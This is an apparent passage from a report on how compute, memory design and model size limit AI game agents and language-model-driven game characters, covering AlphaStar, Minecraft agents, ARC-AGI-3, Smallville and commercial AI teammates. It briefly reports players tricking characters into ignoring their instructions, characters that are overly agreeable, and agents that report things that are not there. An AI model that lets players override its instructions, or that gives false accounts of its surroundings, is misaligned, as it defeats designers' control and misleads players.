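The network then improved through reinforcement learning in a league of agents. In ordinary self-play, an agent can keep relearning the same strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who learns to beat rock, then paper, then scissors, and then has to relearn how to beat rock. The league therefore included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

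An early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), each agent had trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and had played up to 200 years of game time. The matches used one map and one of the game's three races. The agent could also see all the visible units at once, while a person has to move the camera. Komincz later beat a prototype that also had to move the camera, though it had trained for only a week.

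The final version of AlphaStar had to use the camera, was limited to about 22 actions every five seconds, and could play all three races. It finished above 99.8% of ranked players on the game's public servers. Twelve agents had each trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days. The Register (2019) calculated that renting this hardware at Google's public prices would have cost $3.2 million. Oriol Vinyals, who led the work, estimated in Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* that AlphaStar had played for roughly 200 years.

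OpenAI Five practised for more than 200 times as long as DeepMind's AlphaStar. The games are too different for an exact comparison, but AlphaStar's use of recorded human games probably explains much of the gap. In *StarCraft II* an agent has to take thousands of actions before it wins or loses, and DeepMind thought it had almost no chance of discovering good strategies without some prior knowledge. Vinyals and colleagues tested this in smaller experiments with a fixed amount of practice. An agent that used no human data reached an Elo rating of 149, well below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" bot. Imitation without any practice gave 936, and the full method gave 1,540. More computing power might have made up some of the difference.

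### Expensive to train and cheap to run

Running a trained agent takes far less hardware than training it. The version of AlphaStar that beat Wünsch and Komincz ran on a single desktop graphics card. OpenAI Five's network had 159 million parameters and made 7.5 decisions a second for each hero. If each decision takes two FLOP per parameter, a rough rule for networks of this kind, running all five heroes takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about a thousandth of a PlayStation 5's peak speed.

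Sony's racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, learned by driving on a bank of PlayStation 4 consoles, as Wurman, Barrett and colleagues described in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022). It was faster than most people within a day or two, but it took more than ten days and about 45,000 hours of driving to become faster than the best. In October 2021 a team of four Sophy cars beat four of the world's best *Gran Turismo* drivers by 104 points to 52. In 2023 Sony added Sophy to *Gran Turismo 7*, where it runs on the same PlayStation 5 that draws the race.

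OpenAI Five needed thousands of times more practice than Sophy. Racing is easier to learn than Dota 2 in one important respect, because a driver finds out within seconds whether a corner went well. A faster console could leave more processing time for other tasks, but it would not make Sophy a better driver. Sony would have to train Sophy for longer or find a better training method to do that.

A studio can train a racing agent by running many races at once and timing every lap. To train Belethor, the Skyrim shopkeeper, in the same way, it would need thousands of simulated customers who talked, haggled and stole as people do, and a way to score how he dealt with them.

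### The Minecraft diamond

*Dota 2* and *StarCraft II* each had one famous agent, so it is hard to tell how much computing a better method would have saved. *Minecraft* allows a better comparison because several groups have trained agents to obtain a diamond, starting with nothing in a randomly generated world. The player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron, smelt the iron to make another pickaxe, and dig deep enough to find a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes.

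OpenAI trained a network to play *Minecraft* by learning from videos. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a network to guess the controls from the picture alone, then used it to label 70,000 hours of *Minecraft* videos from the internet. Another network learned to imitate the labelled videos and then improved by reinforcement learning. It found a diamond in almost 20% of ten-minute games. People who were trying to make a diamond pickaxe found a diamond in 15% of theirs.

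DreamerV3 needed no recordings. It uses a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen after each action. The agent practises inside these predictions as well as in the game. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), published in *Nature* in 2025, it was the first algorithm to find diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch without human data or a prearranged series of lessons. Every agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of continuous play at the game's normal speed of 20 steps a second.

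*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain a diamond in Minecraft after learning entirely from recordings. Its world model learned from recorded human play, and the agent then practised only in the model's predictions, never in the game itself.

| | Video pretraining (2022) | DreamerV3 (2023) | Dreamer 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 70,000 hours of video, 2,000 hours of recorded controls | None | About 2,500 hours with recorded controls |
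| Agent's own play | About 27 years | 58 days | None |
| Hardware | 720 graphics processors, then 80 and about 57,000 processor cores | 1 graphics processor | 256 to 1,024 TPUs |
| Training time | 9 days, then 6 days | About 9 days | – |
| Diamonds | Almost 20% of 10-minute games | At least one per agent during training | 0.7% of 60-minute games |

OpenAI's agent used hundreds of times more processor-days than DreamerV3, but DreamerV3 played an easier version of the game. Blocks broke much faster than usual, and the agent could make a tool with a single command. OpenAI's agent had to drag items around the crafting menu with a mouse, and Dreamer 4 also used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. DreamerV3 also met a much lower standard, finding one diamond during a long training run, while OpenAI's agent found one in every fifth game. DreamerV3 is good evidence that a world model can replace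 human recordings, but the comparison does not show that one graphics processor could have matched OpenAI's success rate.

Dreamer 4 is easier to compare with the part of OpenAI's agent that learned only from recordings. Dreamer 4 did substantially better with 100 times less data, by its paper's count. That figure seems to include the roughly 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected before filtering. Compared with the 70,000 hours OpenAI kept, the reduction is closer to thirtyfold. A version of Dreamer 4 that only imitated people, without practicing inside the world model, was less reliable and slower. But Dreamer 4 had two billion parameters and trained on hundreds of chips, so its method reduced the data and play needed, though not necessarily the computation.

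None of these agents learned as quickly as a person. Experienced players need 20 minutes, not counting the time they spent learning the game, but even a beginner does not need 58 days of continuous play. A beginner already knows what trees, stone and tools are, and can look up the recipe for a pickaxe. OpenAI gave its agent some of this knowledge through videos, which is a reason to expect more from models that have already learned from many kinds of text and images.

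### One agent for many games

Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini model, in November 2025. It plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse, and it can follow instructions in games it has not trained on. The original SIMA completed 31% of complex tasks, compared with 71% for people. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's performance.

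SIMA 2 first learned from recordings of people playing. Gemini then set it new tasks and judged its attempts, so it could practise in an unfamiliar game without more recordings or a hand-written score. This removes some of the work of adapting an agent to each new game, although the practice still takes computation. DeepMind acknowledged that the agent struggled with long tasks and that its memory was kept short so that it could respond quickly. A faster machine could process a longer memory in the same time, so the short memory was at least partly a hardware limit.

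### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its benchmark of the same name, which measures how quickly an agent can learn an unfamiliar game. The benchmark has 135 small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and it does not tell the player the rules or the goal. Nothing happens until the player acts, so reaction speed does not matter.

The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is the number of actions taken by a slightly better than average player among those who completed it. A player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% of the credit for that level, and one who takes ten times as many earns 1%. The Foundation reports that people can solve every game, meaning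 that at least two of the ten finished each one. A full score is therefore well above what a typical person would achieve.

In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises the Foundation's examination in May of 160 attempts by two newer models. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43% at a cost of about $10,000. The models often mistook a new game for an old one such as Tetris or Breakout. They also noticed details without connecting them. In the game cd82, the player must turn a container and pour paint to copy a picture. By its sixth move, Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out which action turned the container and which poured the paint, but it never realised it had to line the container up before pouring.

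Six months later, the leading models had almost perfect scores. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with scores on the standard setup from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Best score | Score with the standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.1% | – |
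| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9% | 62.7% |

In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and a program condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed in July how much this mattered. Until then, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of cd82. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

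Tests of GPT-6 Astra isolate the effect of software unusually well because the model and its level of reasoning effort stayed the same. The standard setup scored 54.8% and cost $40,705, while a setup that kept the model's reasoning scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. The second setup did better for less money because the model could reuse work that it would otherwise have had to repeat. In this case, at least, memory management limited performance, and spending more on hardware would have been a poor substitute for fixing it.

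Spending more computation on each move could also save money. With the standard setup, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. At maximum effort, it ran for longer before each action but finished in fewer actions.

The competing explanations for what had held the models back are both about software. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the main difficulty was perception, meaning how a model turns a grid of numbers into objects and positions. The ARC Prize Foundation had rejected that explanation for the leading models, pointing out that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a program that researchers had written around it. But the model still scored 0% on another game with the same program, so success on one game was weak evidence about the rest.

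It is harder to say why the models themselves improved so much between March and September. New models usually combine more training compute with new methods and data, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. Companies may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. The Foundation suspected this with its earlier tests, after Gemini 3 used their colour code without being told it. The Foundation keeps the games used for official scores private and made them different from the public ones, which reduces but does not remove this risk.

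An offline competition gives a better idea of what is possible without a large company's data centre. Entrants' programs had to play games they had never seen, without a network connection. Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, far more than any leading model scored in the spring. Unlike those models, its program was designed for this benchmark, so the result is weaker evidence of general ability. It does show that a program can learn many unfamiliar games efficiently without using the largest models while it plays.

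### Do agents now learn as fast as people?

The best models learn these games in as few actions as people do. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The earlier OpenAI Five and Dreamer agents needed thousands of times more practice than a person.

A person still costs far less than GPT-6 Astra on ARC Prize's 55 test games. The model's best run averaged about $340 per game. The designers intended people to finish a game in about 20 minutes, which would cost $10 at a wage of $30 an hour. The benchmark counts only moves in the game, not the reasoning between them. At $340 per game, a studio could not afford to have every shopkeeper character work out every new situation from first principles, even if players were willing to wait.

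The games also leave out much of what makes playing a character difficult, including time pressure, conversation and other people. The models that did badly at AI GameStore's short games in early 2026 are now out of date, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly such scores can change. But a model that needs a pause before it notices a bucket on its character's head would still be too slow to play a shopkeeper who has to prevent theft.

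These comparisons also depend on what counts as practice. GPT-6 Astra learned each puzzle in a few dozen or a few hundred moves, but only after training on an enormous amount of other material. A person also starts with years of experience. DreamerV3 started with none, so its 58 days make it look slower to learn than it is. For a game studio, the source of the experience matters less than who pays for it. OpenAI had to pay for 45,000 years of play in one game and could use the result only in that game, while the cost of training a general model is spread over everyone who uses it.

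## What do characters driven by language models still get wrong?

A language model has learned a lot about how shopkeepers talk, haggle and react to thieves, so a studio can use one without training it on thousands of simulated customers. But the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It works only from its prompt, the text the game sends it each time. If the prompt doesn't mention last night's theft, the shopkeeper will greet the thief as a stranger. Much of the research since 2023 has therefore been about what to put in the prompt.

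### The 25 characters of Smallville

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built Smallville, a simulated town with 25 characters that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT. Each character started with a paragraph about their job, family and neighbours. John Lin, for example, runs a pharmacy counter and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague.

The language model chose what the characters said and did, and a program around it managed their memories in four steps:

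1. The program records what a character does and notices as a list of dated sentences, the memory stream. One entry might be that the refrigerator is empty.
2. Before the character acts, the program retrieves the most useful entries and puts them in the prompt.
3. Two or three times a day, the model draws general conclusions from recent entries. Park and colleagues call these reflections, and the program adds them to the list.
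4. The model plans the character's day, and the program stores the plan in the same list.

Retrieval is necessary because the list soon becomes too long for the model to read. The program gives every entry a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The recency score shrinks by 0.5% for each game hour since the program last retrieved the entry, so it falls to 89% of its starting value after a day and 43% after a week. The model rates each event's importance from 1 to 10 when it happens. It rated tidying a room 2 and asking someone out on a date 8. To measure relevance, the program turns each entry and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares the lists. It rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1 and adds them.

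Suppose a thief returns to a shop a week after stealing from it. The shopkeeper's memory of the theft might score 0.3 for recency, 0.9 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, for a total of 2.1. His memory of sweeping the floor that morning might score 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 1.2. The theft therefore goes into the prompt ahead of the sweeping.

Reflection starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. The program shows the model the last 100 entries and asks for three questions those entries could answer. It then retrieves entries for each question and asks the model for conclusions and the evidence for each. A student called Klaus chose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed but hardly knew, until reflections were included, when he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

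The model plans a character's day by dividing it into five to eight parts, then into hours, then into periods of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, it would have the character Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. At each step, the program also prompts the model to decide whether the character should react to anything nearby. If so, the model rewrites the rest of the plan. For example, when a user set a stove to "burning", the character Isabella turned it off and made breakfast again.

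### How much the memory helped

Park and colleagues interviewed the characters after two simulated days, then removed parts of the program and asked the same questions again. They also paid online workers to answer in the characters' place. A hundred people ranked the five sets of answers by believability. The ratings below come from those rankings and work much like Elo ratings in chess.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
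|---|---|
| Full program | 29.9 |
| No reflection | 26.9 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.6 |
| Online workers | 23.0 |
| No memory of any kind | 21.2 |

The language model was the same in every version, so the program around it limited how believable the characters were. The test probably understates the difference, because the full program had run the characters for two days before even the reduced versions were interviewed. Beating the online workers means less, because they were not professional writers. Like the BotPrize, the interviews tested only whether the characters seemed human.

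In a harder test, which ran for two simulated days, Park and colleagues gave a character named Isabella the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The news reached 12 other characters, but only five came. Of the other seven, three said they were busy, and four said they were interested but never made plans to go.

Characters sometimes failed to retrieve the right memories. Tom knew that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but wasn't sure there was a party. Characters also made things up. Isabella invented a detail about a candidate's plans, and Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the eighteenth-century economist. Some characters walked into shops after closing time or into an occupied bathroom meant for one person.

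The characters were also too polite and agreeable. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for her party, even one for a Shakespeare reading that had nothing to do with her interests. Eventually she said she was very interested in literature.

### The cost in 2023 and now

The two-day simulation took several days to run and cost thousands of dollars. *Lyfe Agents* (2023), which describes a cheaper design, assumes a total of $2,000 and 16 waking hours a day, or $2.50 per character for each game hour. Because game time usually passes faster than real time, it estimates a cost of $25 per character for each hour of a player's time.

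Better software soon reduced the cost. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) describes a program that reuses old plans and keeps short summaries of relationships. Once it had built up a stock of plans, it cost 31.1% as much to run as the original.

Park and colleagues did not publish the number of tokens they used, so current prices give only a rough idea of what their simulation would cost today. *E2SIM* (2026), a study of simulated everyday behaviour, lists GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. If a shopkeeper's prompt has 3,000 tokens and his reply has 50, each reply costs about $0.00066. The $2.50 that one character cost per game hour in 2023 would now buy about 3,800 such replies.

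Generating replies is cheap for one player but expensive for a popular game. In *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*, Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026) imagine a million daily players who each have 50 exchanges with characters. At the same price, the replies would cost $33,000 a day. If the model also wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each reply, the cost would nearly double.

### What 42 papers found

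Mian and colleagues screened 377 publications and examined 42 in detail. Of the 42 systems, 25 kept recent conversation in the prompt, but only 13 had any long-term memory. Only six used retrieval to look up stored information or skills when needed. About half of the papers were about simulations and task-solving agents, such as programs that play *Minecraft* alone, for which memory of past conversations may matter less.

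Characters often contradicted themselves within a session and lost track of the story between sessions. Several teams had tried to fix this with summaries, retrieval or separate short-term and long-term memories, but Mian and colleagues found no design that kept a character consistent across many sessions. They suggest that memory and a stable identity may now be bigger obstacles than writing good dialogue.

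Researchers can't easily tell which designs work best because they have no shared test of believability. Some teams use questionnaires about enjoyment, while others count completed tasks or compare the wording of replies with reference answers. Sixteen of the 42 papers did not compare their system with anything. User studies typically had about 25 to 30 participants, often students at one university, which is enough to detect only large differences.

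The evidence is also getting old. The search ended in February 2026, and much of the research used GPT-4, GPT-4o or small models run locally. Mian and colleagues warn that their figures may soon be out of date. The problems they describe could therefore come from old models, poor memory designs or both.

### Forty meetings with the same person

One way to separate these causes is to keep the same model and change its memory. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) had pairs of characters meet 40 times. At every meeting, each character had a private goal, such as persuading the other to give to charity, which might be harder if the other had already given to a different one. GPT-4 scored how believable the characters were and how well they achieved their goals.

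In one version, the prompt contained the full record of every earlier meeting. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all became less believable and worse at achieving their goals as the record grew, and GPT-4o declined fastest. The models confused old goals with new ones and sometimes took on the other character's identity. People who played the same role did well throughout.

In the other version, the program replaced each meeting with a summary of 200 to 300 words, covering what had happened, which persuasion tactics had worked and what the characters had learned about each other. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 then scored almost perfectly across the 40 meetings, and Llama 3.1's scores fell much less.

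A lack of computing power cannot explain the first result. All three models could accept the full record, and they did worse with it than with the summaries, even though reading it takes more computation. The limit for this failure was the design of the memory. The size of the decline is less certain, because the scoring was harsh. A character lost five points out of ten for each kind of mistake on a checklist, so two kinds reduced the score to zero.

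The summaries may have helped mainly by removing distractions, since most of the meetings could go well without any knowledge of the past. Goel and Zhu then wrote five harder meetings that depended on earlier ones. The models stayed believable, but their goal scores fell sharply, while people's did not. The summaries may have left out important details, or the models may have failed to use them. The experiment does not show which, so it is unclear whether a better summary or a better model would help more.

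### Characters who should change

Characters can also be too consistent. A trusting shopkeeper, for example, should become more careful after several thefts. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of change using characters from novels, where the changes are already written. In one question, a former bully asks Harry Potter for help ten years later. According to the answer key, Harry should refuse early in the series, hesitate in the middle and agree near the end.

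The test used 1,754 situations and 25 characters from five novels. Each of six models was tested with six kinds of background information. The most basic prompt gave only the character's name and the current chapter. Other versions added chapter summaries or retrieved passages. The new method supplied a "character arc", which describes each phase of a character's development up to the current chapter. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B have 8 billion and 32 billion parameters.

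| Model | Name and chapter only | Best of the other methods | Character arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.2 | 40.9 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.7 | 47.4 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.4 | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with extra training | 43.0 | 48.5 | 56.9 |

These results resemble the shopkeeper table from the beginning, but with real numbers. Compared with giving Qwen3-8B only a name and chapter, switching to the larger Qwen model adds 6.5 points, supplying the character arc adds 5.9, and doing both adds 12.9. Model size and memory design both limit performance on this task, about equally over this range.

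The extra training used examples of how other characters should behave at different stages. With that training and a character arc, the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro given only a name and chapter. A studio that can't afford to run a large model could therefore make up some of the difference with better data and memory.

The gain from character arcs may be exaggerated, because the same automated process wrote both the arcs and the answer key. But the content of the arcs clearly mattered. When Song and colleagues substituted another character's arc in the same format, the two models that had gained most lost most or all of the benefit. A short label for the current phase, about a fortieth as long as the full arc, worked nearly as well for two of the three models tested, so this kind of memory need not take much computation.

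Game writers could label the changes in a character that they have planned. Changes caused by the player are harder to label, because the game must decide during play whether three thefts have made a friendly shopkeeper suspicious.

### When better memory needs a better model

Park and colleagues expected their characters to improve as language models improved. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, tested something close to this by running the 2023 program with newer models. They also added a lasting emotional state, because characters in the original program could argue and show no sign of it when they next met.

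The new program keeps three numbers for each character, which measure how pleasant its mood is, how energetic it feels and how much in control it feels. It updates the numbers after every exchange and again during reflection. If nothing new happens, the emotions lose half their strength every two hours. The program also stores emotions with memories and puts a description of the emotions in the prompt.

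Three language models judged the results. The table gives the average of their scores for believability, out of 10.

| Model | 2023 program | Program with lasting emotions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 8.2 |

Newer and more capable models did not make the characters more believable in the old program. The new program made characters less believable when they ran on the weakest model, perhaps because that model exaggerated the emotions in its prompt. Using more capable models with the new program worked far better than either change alone. As with the Transformer, the benefit of a better method depended on the model's capability, so a studio that tested the new program only on a small model would have rejected it.

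Software changes reduced some failures even on the small model. GPT-4o mini's score for keeping its emotions consistent over time rose from 2.3 to 4.9. The simulations covered only 12 game hours, though, so they can't show whether a character would hold a grudge for a week.

The models that came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026 are newer than GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and they may also be much better at playing characters. But Fu and colleagues' results suggest that putting a newer model into an old program could hide much of the improvement.

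### Mistakes with no clear comparison

The causes of some Smallville mistakes are harder to separate. Park and colleagues suspected that the characters were too agreeable because the developers had trained the model to follow instructions. If so, a larger model trained the same way might be just as agreeable. Better memory might even worsen the problem by preserving opinions that characters had adopted out of politeness. Different training seems the most likely remedy, but Park and colleagues did not compare models trained differently.

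Park and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy for the crowded bathroom, describing it as a "one-person bathroom". This would need no extra computing power, but a designer would have to foresee the mistake. A more capable model might work out the rule from the situation, as a person would. They tested neither option.

Characters driven by language models also invent facts, which 26 of the papers in Mian and colleagues' review list as an open problem. Retrieval can give a model the right facts, but the model may not use them. The review also found no paper that directly measured how much worse characters get when a studio switches to a smaller model. One team reported that a model with three billion parameters could not give its characters distinct personalities, but they observed this in only one game.

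### What designers need to control

A character could remember everything and still be unsuitable for a commercial game. Writers need to keep secrets until the right moment, make sure essential clues appear and keep the dialogue within the game's age rating. They can read every line of a script before release, but they can't read every reply a language model might generate, and a small change in the prompt can produce a different one.

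Most designers rely on instructions in the prompt. Mian and colleagues found prompt templates in 38 of the 42 systems, but tools for designers without technical training in only five. These instructions often fail. In one project, the descriptions of characters' personalities were short, and the model filled the gaps with violence nobody had asked for. Players of the mystery game *Vaudeville* tricked characters into ignoring their instructions and told one another how.

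A model that follows instructions more reliably should make fewer accidental mistakes. More inference compute could also help by letting a second model check each line before the player sees it. But only two of the 42 systems included any safeguard of this kind, and the review cites no measurement of how much a larger model would help. Writers still could not read every line in advance, even with a very reliable model.

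One team avoided the problem by using the language model only during development. The model wrote several versions of each line in different emotional tones, and a simple algorithm chose between them during play. This gives the studio full control and needs very little computing power on the player's machine. But the character again has nothing suitable to say if a player does something the writers did not expect. The need for control limits this design, and a faster machine or a better memory would not change that.

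Studios could allow more freedom if they had better ways to test it. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), Ryu, Kim and colleagues at the games company KRAFTON wrote 32 questions about a simulated family. One was whether a character who agrees to fetch coffee does so. Recordings of ordinary play often contained no relevant event, so the researchers added a character, controlled by a language model, that deliberately caused arguments, broke promises and asked for favours.

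This tester found enough evidence to answer 92% of the questions, compared with 56% for a language model that only read recordings. People had judged 144 of 258 cases to be failures. The tester identified 87 of them, and the model that read recordings identified 12. These figures don't give a failure rate for language models, because some of the characters chose their actions at random. But the comparison shows that an automated judge can miss most mistakes if nobody creates the situations that reveal them.

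A tester controlled by a model might try putting a bucket on a shopkeeper's head, but only if the model or a person thought of it. The tester was least reliable when judging memory, where it agreed with people only 33% of the time. To judge whether a character has remembered something, the tester must find the original event in a long record, which the characters also find difficult.

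## Can a player's own machine run a convincing character?

A language model can run on the player's own machine if it shares the graphics card with the game. Two large games companies, Krafton and Ubisoft, have recently tried this with computer-controlled teammates for shooting games.

### A teammate on an 8 GB card

In Krafton's *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, dozens of players land on an island, search for weapons and fight until one side is left. For two weeks in June 2026, players could team up with Ella, a character who listens through the microphone, talks back, collects equipment and fights. This was the first public test of a project called PUBG Ally.

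Ella depends on three neural networks, all of which run on the player's machine. One turns speech into text, a language model with 2 billion parameters decides what to say and do, and another network turns the reply into speech. Krafton's developers describe the process in Nvidia's *Q&A*:

1. The player speaks, or something happens in the match.
2. The language model requests the information it needs, such as Ella's condition, nearby items or the state of the fighting. The game answers in plain sentences, for example that she has 24 of 30 bullets left.
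3. The model writes a line of speech, an instruction for the game, or both.
4. A behaviour tree carries out the instruction.

The behaviour tree also handles movement, aiming and reactions to gunfire without waiting for the language model. Krafton put a lot of engineering work into dividing tasks between the two. Hösch and colleagues had divided them in much the same way.

Krafton also simplified Ella's task by limiting her to one map (Sanhok), one mode and a fixed list of items. Between matches, the game stores the player's name, favourite weapons and landing places, and the results of earlier games. One playtester asked her to look out for a Beryl rifle, and in later matches she found one without a reminder.

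In an interview published by Nvidia, Krafton's developers say that players valued Ella's responsiveness and came to treat her as a lasting teammate. They tested her with more than a thousand players, but they report comments rather than scores, and Nvidia sells the graphics cards that the mode requires.

Some reviewers were much less impressed. PCGamesN's *PUBG's new AI teammate is somehow more useless than my friends* describes Ella marking an enemy more than 200 metres away and then saying there are no enemies in sight. She also says a supply crate has gone when it is still there. NoFrag's *Bêta Jusqu'au 30 Juin De PUBG Ally, L'alliée IA Dégénérative* compares her reaction time to an oyster's and calls her unable to make decisions. TweakTown was more hopeful, but it was judging from early demonstrations.

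These are brief impressions, but the contradictions are significant because Krafton had trained the model to check the game's data before making a claim. The model may have failed to check, or the system that marked the enemy may have used information the model could not request. Better software could fix either problem. A larger model might also check more reliably, but it would need more memory.

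PUBG's *Patch Notes* (2026) advise players to lower their graphics settings or resolution if Ella seems slow. Doing so frees part of the graphics card for her without changing her program, so hardware limits her speed on at least some machines. The minimum is an RTX 2080 Ti or RTX 3060 with 8 GB of video memory, and PUBG recommends an RTX 4070 with 12 GB.

### Ubisoft's Teammates

Ubisoft (2025) built Teammates as a research project and tested it with a few hundred players. The player gives spoken orders to two soldiers, Sofia and Pablo, and can ask an assistant called Jaspar for help. In an early scene the player has no weapon and has to tell the soldiers where to hide, whom to attack and when. As with Ella, hand-written trees handle shooting and taking cover, while a language model interprets what the player wants.

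*Ubisoft's 'Teammates' demo showcases the future of AI NPCs* (GamesBeat, 2025) reports that its writer played the demo for more than an hour without hearing a repeated line. Ubisoft paid for the writer's travel. The soldiers in the demo followed most orders but could refuse ones that put them at risk. A character named Jaspar told players to look for health packs that did not exist. He also could not read graffiti, because the model received only written descriptions of the world and nobody had described the graffiti. A faster machine would not supply the missing description. A model that could read images might solve the problem, but it would need more computation.

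At first, the characters took more than three seconds to respond. Ubisoft wanted the whole exchange to take less than two, because even a correct action does not look intelligent if it comes too late. According to Computer Weekly's *In video games of the future, your AI teammates will actually listen* (2026), the engineers reached 1.5 seconds through three changes:

- They switched to faster models for recognising speech, choosing actions and producing voices.
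- They had the character begin the first action while the language model was still writing the rest of its answer, and played the voice in pieces as it became ready.
- They removed repetition from the prompts, which had been more than 10,000 tokens long, and so shortened them by 30%.

The result is well below the 2.6 to 15 seconds in Mian and colleagues' review, but it came from a version whose language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran in a data centre. Ubisoft also ran Teammates entirely on the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, two of the most powerful consumer graphics cards, using a language model with 4 billion parameters. Computer Weekly gives no response time for the local version.

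### The arithmetic for one character

A language model generates one token at a time. For each token, it reads every parameter from memory and performs about two operations per parameter, so a model with 2 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP per token.

A model with 2 billion parameters fills 4 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely, and at 4 bits the same model fills 1 GB. Krafton quantised Ella's model but did not say to how many bits. Ubisoft used 4 bits for speed and 8 for quality.

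The model also stores the results of its calculations on the prompt so it does not have to repeat them for every new token. If this record takes 0.1 GB per thousand tokens, which is plausible for a small model, a 3,000-token prompt adds 0.3 GB, for a total of 1.3 GB.

If the character writes ten tokens a second, about three times as fast as people speak, it needs 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. (Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 25,000 times higher.) The card must also read the 1.3 GB ten times a second, or 13 GB per second.

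An 8 GB RTX 3060 can perform about 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and read memory at about 240 GB per second. Suppose the game leaves free 2 GB of memory and a tenth of the card's compute and memory bandwidth. The table compares what is left with the needs of one character, and of ten characters sharing one copy of the model.

| | Left over by the game | One character | Ten characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video memory | 2 GB | 1.3 GB | 4 GB |
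| Reading from memory | 24 GB/s | 13 GB/s | 40 GB/s |
| Arithmetic while speaking | 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s |

One character uses 65% of the free memory, 54% of the free reading capacity and 3% of the free arithmetic, so memory would run out first if the studio chose a larger model. A model with 4 billion parameters would fill all 2 GB of free memory before processing a prompt.

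Even the smaller model is a tight fit, because the speech networks need memory too. The voice model in Ubisoft's local version has 400 million parameters, which would take 0.8 GB at 16 bits each and push the total past 2 GB. NoFrag guessed that Ella uses 6 GB, but that would leave only 2 GB for a demanding game on the smallest cards Krafton supports.

Arithmetic matters more before the character starts to speak, when the model must process the prompt. Processing 3,000 tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP, or about nine seconds with a tenth of the card. Lower-precision arithmetic could make this several times faster, but it would still be slow for a firefight.

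Krafton avoids most of this work by keeping Ella's instructions the same from one turn to the next, so the model can reuse its record of them. If only 100 tokens are new, the work takes 0.3 seconds instead of nine. That is 30 times as fast, whereas replacing the RTX 3060 with an RTX 4090 would make it only about 6.5 times as fast.

Ubisoft's longer prompts cause the same problem on better hardware. A model with 4 billion parameters needs 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP to read one of these 7,000-token prompts from the beginning. This would occupy an entire RTX 4090 for about 0.7 seconds, leaving no capacity for the graphics.

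### Ten characters

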